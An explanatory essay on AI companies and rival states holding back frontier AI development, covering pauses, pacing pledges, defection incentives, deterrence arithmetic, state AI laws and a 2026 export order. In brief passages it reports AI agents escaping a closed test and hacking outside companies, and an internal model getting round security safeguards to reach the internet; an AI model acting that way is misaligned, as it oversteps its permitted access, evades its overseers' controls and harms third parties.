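# Restraint Among AI Companies and Restraint Among Rival States

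## What it means for firms or states to hold back, and to defect

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is a company's or government's decision to slow or stop work on more capable AI systems when it could have continued. For years, most calls for it came from academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres. In 2026 the demand spread to the AI industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a "need to pace it".

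The argument for restraint is that it allows more time to make AI safer. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he fears AI capabilities are outrunning the work that keeps such systems under control, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test and hacked into at least two outside companies.

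Companies and governments face the same obstacle to holding back. Each loses ground if it holds back while its rivals carry on, and gains ground if it carries on while they hold back. Rivals would all benefit from an agreement to hold back if they all kept it. Companies in one country make such agreements under a government with courts and police, but states make theirs in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements.

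### What frontier companies do, and where self-improvement comes in

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two countries, divides the same compute among serving customers, capability research to train stronger models, and safety research to make models less likely to cause harm. The pause stops capability research in both countries but lets safety research continue.

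People are the other input, and their part in the work has changed quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* records that by August, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The code and research figures are both Anthropic's own measurements.

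Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI can build its successors with little or no human work. No company claims to have crossed it. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. On 30 November, Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors alone but might do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

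An ordinary technical lead tends to shrink because competitors learn from the leader. In Gan's scenario, about 81% of the initial progress of a follower six months behind comes from this diffusion. Past the threshold, the leader's advantage might instead compound. GovAI argues that only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can run in many copies at once.

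Gan's numbers give an idea of the effect. The scenario runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second. Six months is a modest lag in most industries, but a rival that far behind on the same path would have reached only the leader's month-12 level when the leader finished, with more than half the scale still to cover.

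The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors, in a paper published by GovAI, conclude that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for a company or a state. They also conclude that even the prospect of such an advantage could provoke an international conflict.

None of this is certain. The same authors say that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent such an acceleration. In the growth model of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth becomes explosive only if the feedback between research sectors and the wider economy meets a particular condition. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, thinks the big companies are riding a "hype train".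 Gan's scenario also rests on assumed parameters, including a tenfold rise in research speed over that period. Still, the advantage a party expects tempts it to break an agreement, so a government convinced that first place is decisive will act on that belief even if the sceptics turn out to be right.

### Pause, pacing and defection

A pause is an agreed or self-imposed stop to a defined kind of AI development. According to Anthropic, the definition has to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

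Pacing, as Amodei describes it, means slowing capability gains without halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a slower pace. For example, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds such measures far too weak and uses the analogy of a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, then revised that to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. He thinks the driver should stop.

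*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a speed limit and a full stop as the mild and intense forms of one measure, a limit on the size of new training runs. The difference is probably larger for anyone checking compliance, because a large training run is itself a breach of a full stop, while a speed limit requires an inspector to measure the rate of progress, and the two sides can dispute the measurement.

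A company or state defects when it continues, openly or secretly, something it has agreed to stop or slow. A company that races ahead without having promised anything may be reckless, but it is not defecting.

Unlike a secret violation, open withdrawal prompts the rival to resume work, so the party that withdraws gains only the head start it can build before the rival is back at work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of agreements that rely on controls built into chips, judges an agreement's stability by how little defecting first increases a party's chance of winning the race.

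If one party violates an agreement in secret, its rival keeps holding back, so the violator's lead grows until the violation is discovered. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, and adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that every party will want assurance against secret projects.

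### Greed and fear

A party can have two separate reasons to defect. One is greed, the desire to gain by moving ahead while its rival holds back. The other is fear that the rival will cheat and leave it behind.

Gan models holding back and defecting as a game in which two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose to pause or to advance. The payoffs below come from the worked example, with the leader's first in each cell. They are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the national values behind them.

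| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries do better pausing together (2.5) than racing (1.0). A lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 gain, and saved development costs account for the other 0.6. Yet without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing, so greed is a motive to advance. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by pausing, so fear is a motive to advance. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to "any lab or country" that slows alone.

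Fear and greed call for different remedies. A party moved only by fear would keep its word if it could see that its rival was doing the same. A greedy party might still defect, and might be even more tempted to, since a rival that has certainly stopped is the easiest to overtake. Much of what the companies say in public expresses fear. OpenAI said that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind faster ones, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* American companies and officials also worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead. These statements may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of motive, because a greedy party would have reason to make them too. Greed on one side can create fear on the other, because the larger the prize, the more reason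 each side has to expect the other to cheat.

### When a secret violation pays

One formula is enough to set out the incentive to cheat. Count complying as zero. Let G, the prize, be what a party gains from a violation that nobody stops in time. Let p, the detection probability, be the chance that others find the violation and answer it in time to matter. Let L, the penalty, be what the violator loses if they do. A secret violation then brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so it pays when

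(1 − p)G > pL.

At the point of indifference the two sides are equal, and solving for p gives the detection probability needed to deter:

p = G/(G + L).

Suppose the prize for cheating undetected is 100 and the penalty for being caught is 25. The party is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of detection is 100/125, or 80%. At 50%, cheating is worth 50 − 12.5 = 37.5 on average, so the party cheats. At 90%, it is worth 10 − 22.5 = −12.5, so the party complies. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the required chance of detection to 50%. With no penalty, detection would have to be certain. The required chance depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the prize, so doubling both original amounts leaves it at 80%.

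Gan's example comes out much lower, at about 32%. Compared with the payoff for mutual restraint, a successful breakout gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, while a country whose rival finds out in time falls back into the race and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The same formula therefore gives 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5). The penalty here is only the end of the agreement, but it is more than twice the gain, compared with a quarter of the gain in the first example. Whether a pause needs modest monitoring or near-total visibility thus depends heavily on the sizes of the gain and the penalty, which nobody has measured.

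Detection only counts towards p if it comes in time. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts cheating 12 months into a pause reaches the leader's frozen level after 8.6 months, so uncovering the programme in the tenth month of cheating adds nothing to p. Deterrence is also weaker than prevention, because a country that cheats despite a 32% chance of detection still succeeds about 68% of the time.

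The formula assumes that the rival is complying, so it accounts only for greed as a motive, and a party that also fears its rival will be harder to deter. It can still classify most proposals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification, which gives each side information about the other, from enforcement, which changes the defector's payoffs. Verification affects p, as do the visibility of data centres and insiders' willingness to report what they know. Courts, liability for harm and a rival's ability to resume its own programme affect L. G depends on the size of the lead that cheating would bring and on investors, because a company that must keep raising money may value a lead more highly.

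### The parties, and the question between them

As of December 2026, the leading US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In September, they and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which covers a follow-up meeting on 3 December, lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the matter, describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence and under the control of the Chinese Communist Party. The US and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's frontier AI development.

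There is already disagreement about which kind of agreement to attempt first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put international coordination ahead of serious domestic regulation in its scenario *AI 2040*. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting at home may be better in practice, partly because slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. Either order raises the question of whether, as AI approaches the self-improvement threshold, it is harder to deter and contain a company that breaks its word to its competitors or a state that breaks its word to a rival.

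## One-sided pauses, conditional pledges and binding agreements

Restraint comes in three grades. In a one-sided pause, a party stops or slows whatever its rivals do. In a conditional pledge, it promises to stop if the others verifiably stop too. In a binding agreement, it accepts a rule that someone else can enforce against it, such as a statute enforced by a regulator.

One-sided pauses, conditional pledges and binding rules deal differently with the fear of falling behind and the greed for the lead. A company that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to take the lead, and it can resume whenever the pause starts to hurt its position. A conditional pledge addresses the fear, because no company has to stop while a rival openly continues, but a greedy rival can still pretend to comply. A binding rule adds a punishment for pretending. In 2026 AI companies practised one-sided restraint on a small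 scale, often spoke about conditional pledges and asked governments for binding rules.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI held back training twice in 2026, each time after a security incident. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that in August the company gave details of a two-week training pause and tighter security after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both decisions resemble a response to an accident more than a concession to competitors.

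The competitive disadvantage that OpenAI reported after the September pause was apparently small. By 19 November, OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's AI newsletter (*AI #195*) put Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on one capability index and three points behind it on another.

Anthropic announced its own steps on 30 November, and Amodei said no incident had prompted them. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Small-scale internal research continues during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical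 employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones still allows some research. Its staff can use the new model for security and safety research during the wait, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei's wording also leaves Anthropic free to keep using the previous model for capability research in those two weeks.

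Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a company's three-month lead over a domestic rival, but only 12% to 23% of a US lead of six to 12 months over China.

The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of the work. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if six weeks passed with no progress, a company working at double speed for the other 46 weeks would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress. Investors did not seem alarmed either, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a one-day move in a newly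 listed share is weak evidence.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's plan. Google evidently did not hold back its products in response to OpenAI's September pause. The releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they are not evidence of how Google will respond to it. Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company trains its models, because it may finish a model well before releasing it.

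### Whether stopping alone only changes who leads

The main argument against a one-sided pause is that it changes who leads the race without slowing it. The blogger Scott Alexander set off a dispute about such pauses in the autumn of 2026 by attacking a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he defines it, SURA requires safety-minded companies and countries to stop even if they expect everyone else to continue, and safety-minded employees to quit.

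In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument he is responding to. Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but unlikely. He expects many of the good outcomes to come from a fallback in which safety-minded companies are ahead when dangerous systems arrive. On his view, if those companies stop now, they lose the lead that would let them be careful later.

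In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) adds a reason why a lead might improve safety. Monitoring during training and delays in risky situations take money and time, and a company needs a lead and some market power to spare them. If the leaders paused, Decker expects the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

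Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this reasoning proves too much. He describes the fallback plan as racing ahead, agreeing on a pause among the careful companies at the critical point, and releasing a safe system just before the others catch up. He argues that this is in practice the same plan that people who openly want their own side to dominate have, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Any company can make that argument about its competitors, and any government about its rivals, so if all of them act on it, none will stop.

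The fallback plan also delays the pause until there is the most to gain from cheating. In the previous section's first example, a prize of 100 and a penalty of 25 required an 80% chance of detection. If the prize has grown to 400 by the time the careful companies agree to stop, the required chance is 400/425, or 94%.

A company could pause without committing to stop permanently. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a frontier company publicly stop what it defines as capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the pause does not lead others to pause. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander's conclusions do not hold for this kind of pause.

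Gan's illustrative payoffs from the previous section show why a time limit matters. Racing gives the leader 1.0, pausing together gives it 2.5, and pausing while the follower advances gives it 0.6. If the leader pauses for good and the follower joins with probability q, pausing beats racing when 2.5q + 0.6(1 − q) exceeds 1.0, or when q is above about 21%. Now suppose the leader resumes after a short trial if the follower doesn't join, and ends with 0.9 instead of 0.6. The required probability then falls to about 6%.

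These odds are modest, but in the same table the follower gets 3.2 for ignoring the pause and 2.5 for joining it. Something outside the game, such as public pressure or the threat of a law, has to persuade the follower to join. The payoffs also describe two countries, while a company with several rivals would need every important rival to follow.

Amodei believes that competition can supply some of that pressure. In his account of a "Race to the Top", responsible practices attract good candidates, customers and press coverage, and other companies copy them to avoid losing out. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

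His evidence is his own recollection of recruiting, and the clearest example from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access. But Mowshowitz finds that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Admitting an inspector also slows a company much less than halting a training run, so OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic here is weak evidence that it would copy a pause.

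Mowshowitz also objects that the Race to the Top works better from the front, and that a company at the front speeds up the field. Amodei partly concedes this. Anthropic's example may therefore lead its rivals both to do more safety work and to develop AI faster. Häggström objects on moral grounds, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not its competitors do the same.

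### Promises that depend on others

Companies have faced calls for a joint pause since at least March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

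Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that the models of 2026 are worth studying, which makes extra time valuable. But as the models have improved, the potential gains from continuing to develop them have also grown.

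Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge and commits Anthropic to delay only while it has a significant lead. A company two months ahead would therefore wait two months at most, and a company level with its rivals would not have to wait. With US developers as close together as Amodei describes, this kind of promise will rarely require a long pause.

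In June the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic runs, ended *When AI builds itself* by raising the possibility of a coordinated pause, in which Anthropic would stop if other developers verifiably did. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid such an arrangement. The June proposal could survive a close race because a company would hold back if its rivals did, whereas under the February policy it holds back because it is ahead and can spare the time.

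The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for less than a pause. According to the AI Futures Project, its signatories want governments to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. A government could do this without slowing AI development. Amodei's September essay goes further, but parts of its plan are conditional. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, but limits on the pace of progress depend on other companies in democratic countries, and global coordination depends on governments such as China's.

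OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should become relative to people. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A shared limit on capability might one day restrain companies, but Altman and Brockman do not promise to stop if others do.

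Irving doubts that a conditional pledge is easier to obtain than a one-sided pause, even though a company that makes one gives up nothing unless its rivals do too. To keep the pledge, a company must judge whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will respond to its own moves, and he observes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause by its existing teams and projects. The June proposal is more difficult in this respect because it leaves the parties to agree on a definition.

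Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. That objection seems to concern a pause that China does not join. Mowshowitz wants him to say more plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends only on the company's own judgement, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would recognise this in time.

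### What a legal waiting period would add

Amodei wants Congress to turn the 14-day experiment into a longer legal requirement. Companies could not use a frontier model significantly more capable than its predecessors to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It is part of a wider proposal under which regulators could block releases, and even internal training, if they found the risks unacceptable. Häggström notes that Amodei does not offer the longer wait unilaterally, so Anthropic would accept it only if its competitors had to do the same.

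The longer waits would add substantially to the total delay. Häggström assumes that there are six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which falls within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both assumptions favor the proposal, because older models could continue doing research during each wait and Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many.

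A fixed wait also restrains a fast developer more than a slow one. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26, however quickly AI does the rest of the work. At the current pace of a few major models a year, a 14-day wait would change little unless new models began to follow one another within weeks.

A law would also apply to companies that have promised nothing, and would remove companies' main excuse for breaking a promise, because their rivals would face the same wait. An agency would decide on extensions, whereas Anthropic now decides itself whether January is soon enough.

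Mowshowitz doubts that these rules would be enforced effectively. Anthropic, he notes, wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law alongside the policy it actually follows, and he fears that less scrupulous companies would game risk reports altogether. Companies could also cheat by labeling capability research as safety research, since much work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

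Critics also see self-interest in the campaign for regulation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from before the September essay, claims in its full headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". It predicts that the next breakthroughs will come from small, unencumbered companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about the November proposals, according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write those rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who would control it.

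The charge of self-interest fits the waiting period less well than it fits some other rules. Mynavi News reports that the proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small company could keep working while Anthropic waited. Among the companies covered, equal waits would tend to preserve the current ranking, which benefits whichever company is ahead. Anthropic may well benefit from a rule that is also good for safety, and its motives do not determine whether the rule would work.

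### Why governments seldom make conditional offers

An American law would bind American companies but not Chinese developers. Covering both would require the two governments to make promises to each other, and governments have offered less on AI than companies have. When Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced an incident reporting hotline and further cooperation with China, which Amodei welcomed. Governments can use a hotline to tell each other about accidents without slowing AI development.

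Governments' positions in the race help to explain their reluctance to agree to a mutual pause. A mutual pause freezes the gap between the parties, so a government that is behind would be promising to stay behind. A government that is ahead worries that its rival will use the pause to catch up in secret. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and urges them not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to close the gap. A government that shares this view will be slow to bargain away its lead.

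Export controls make an offer even harder. Amodei's plan calls for coordinating with China on safety while continuing to limit its access to advanced chips. Washington can see these policies as compatible, because the limits would preserve the American lead if the talks failed. But Beijing could see the plan as a request to slow down from a country that is already trying to slow China's progress. Governments also have less reason than companies to make a conditional offer in public, since they don't gain recruits or customers by doing so, and opponents at home can call it weakness.

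States have made conditional offers to pause when compliance was easier to check than it would be for AI. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The Soviet Union could tell from seismographs and American announcements that the American tests had continued. A government that made the same offer about AI would have to find out whether its rival had stopped training models, and data centres look the same from outside either way.

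## Who can enforce a promise between firms, and who between states

Discovering that a rival has kept training is of little use unless someone can stop or punish it. Courts, regulators and police can do this to companies in one country, which is enforcement from above. States in anarchy must rely on self-enforcement, in which an agreement lasts only while each party expects to lose more from the others' response than it would gain by cheating.

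The consequences of breaking a treaty depend on what other states decide to do. The mildest response is reciprocity, where they stop keeping their side of the bargain. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach by the other. Other states can also impose sanctions, sabotage the offending programme or go to war. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China each hold a veto, so either can block such measures against its own AI programme.

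A state that has been cheated must punish the cheater itself, and it ends up worse off than if nobody had cheated. In Gan's payoffs, a country that answers cheating by resuming its own programme gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. The threat to resume is still believable, because a country that went on pausing alone would get only 0.6.

The state does not enforce every promise between companies. They would normally put a promise in a contract and sue over a breach, but a contract to slow down may itself break antitrust law. For now, regulators and courts can most readily enforce legislation against frontier companies.

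### What the law can do to a frontier company today

Four laws aimed at the largest AI models carry fines:

| Law | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
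| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure, 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The three state laws are very similar, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

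None of these laws forbids a company to train a more capable model, and none mentions promises between competitors. But they could help enforce such a promise indirectly. Illinois will require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and California already does, so a company that wrote a pause into its framework would risk a fine if it secretly kept training. It could drop the pause by changing the framework, which in Illinois means publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is roughly what a conditional pledge needs, because a company could withdraw openly but would be punished for defecting in secret. But only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case under that state's law, so a rival that had kept its own promise could not sue.

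California has already had a dispute of this kind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. A court might not share the group's reading of the law.

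California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That law is much older than SB 53, the state's AI safety law, which did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

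General laws can reach conduct that specific ones miss, but enforcing them takes time. Bonta announced an investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September and sued four months after the attack. A company past the self-improvement threshold might build several generations of models in that time.

### The largest fine against the company's value

*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the funding round before its stock market listing. The largest fine for a single violation under the state laws is $3 million, or about $3 for every $1 million of that value.

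The EU's limit is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' sales for any company. Suppose Anthropic's turnover in the year before a violation was $50 billion. The EU fine could then reach $1.5 billion, or 0.16% of the company's value, while the $3 million state fine would equal about half an hour of revenue. The EU calculates its limit from the preceding financial year, so a company whose sales are multiplying faces a limit that is small relative to its current sales.

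The formula from the first section turns these amounts into detection probabilities. Suppose that secretly breaking a pause would add 1% to the company's value, or $9.65 billion:

| Penalty if caught in time | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $3 million (one state violation) | 99.97% |
| $1.5 billion (EU limit on the assumed turnover) | 87% |
| $9.65 billion (equal to the prize) | 50% |

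An attorney general could count several violations, but it would take more than 3,200, each fined at the highest state rate, to match the prize. The 1% is an assumption, and probably a modest one for a company whose shares once rose 15.9% in a day. A company might also lose customers or owe damages to anyone it had harmed. Still, a company that weighed only the state fines would have almost no reason to comply. The power to halt its business is a much larger threat than the fines.

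### How fast a government stopped one company

The US government used something close to that power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it announced the same day that it was doing so.

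The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the government backed the order with a threat of criminal charges.

The Commerce Department eased the restriction on Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The government had stopped both models in less than a day and took 18 days to let them return in full.

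The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a certain export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

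The order fit the law poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet restricted people from every country. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both grounds assume that answering a foreigner's prompt exports the model. The essay considers this a considerable stretch, because a user sees only the reply and never the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The government could answer that rivals can train their own models on the replies. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

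The department did not consult widely before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". Companies seem to have understood this, as OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request.

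The episode is good evidence of how quickly an order can restrict access to finished models, but this order did not stop any training. Anthropic's American staff could still have used both models to build their successors, which is the activity that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Compliance was also easy to see, because customers lost the service at once. To halt research inside a company, officials would have to know about it and have someone inside confirm that it had ended.

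The speed also made the procedure less fair. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Amodei also calls for mandatory third-party testing and protections against political favouritism in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Such a process would be slower than sending a private letter, but its decisions would be much harder to overturn in court.

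### Promises with nobody above them

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane asked in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) how states cooperate without an enforcer. Part of their answer is what they call the shadow of the future. A state that expects to deal with the same rival again may keep its word today to protect future gains. This works best when governments think long-term, the stakes are similar each time, and each side gets quick, reliable information about the other's actions.

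Gan's payoffs show how this works if the two countries play the game once a year and never cooperate again after a violation. As before, cheating gains 0.7, but the loss of 1.5 now recurs in every later year. Let d be the value a government places on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

0.7 ≤ 1.5 × d/(1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 0.32. Nearly any government that expects to be in office for a while would pass that test.

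If the stakes vary and one year offers a prize of 15 instead of 0.7, with the later losses unchanged, d must be at least 0.91. If the winner of that round gains such a large lead that its rival can no longer retaliate, there are no later losses, and no value of d below 1 is enough. The self-improvement threshold might be such a round. A promise that both governments had kept for years could then fail in that round, when it mattered most.

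The Biological Weapons Convention shows how self-enforcement between states can fail. The treaty, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under the cover of civilian drug research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States raised the matter in 1980, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

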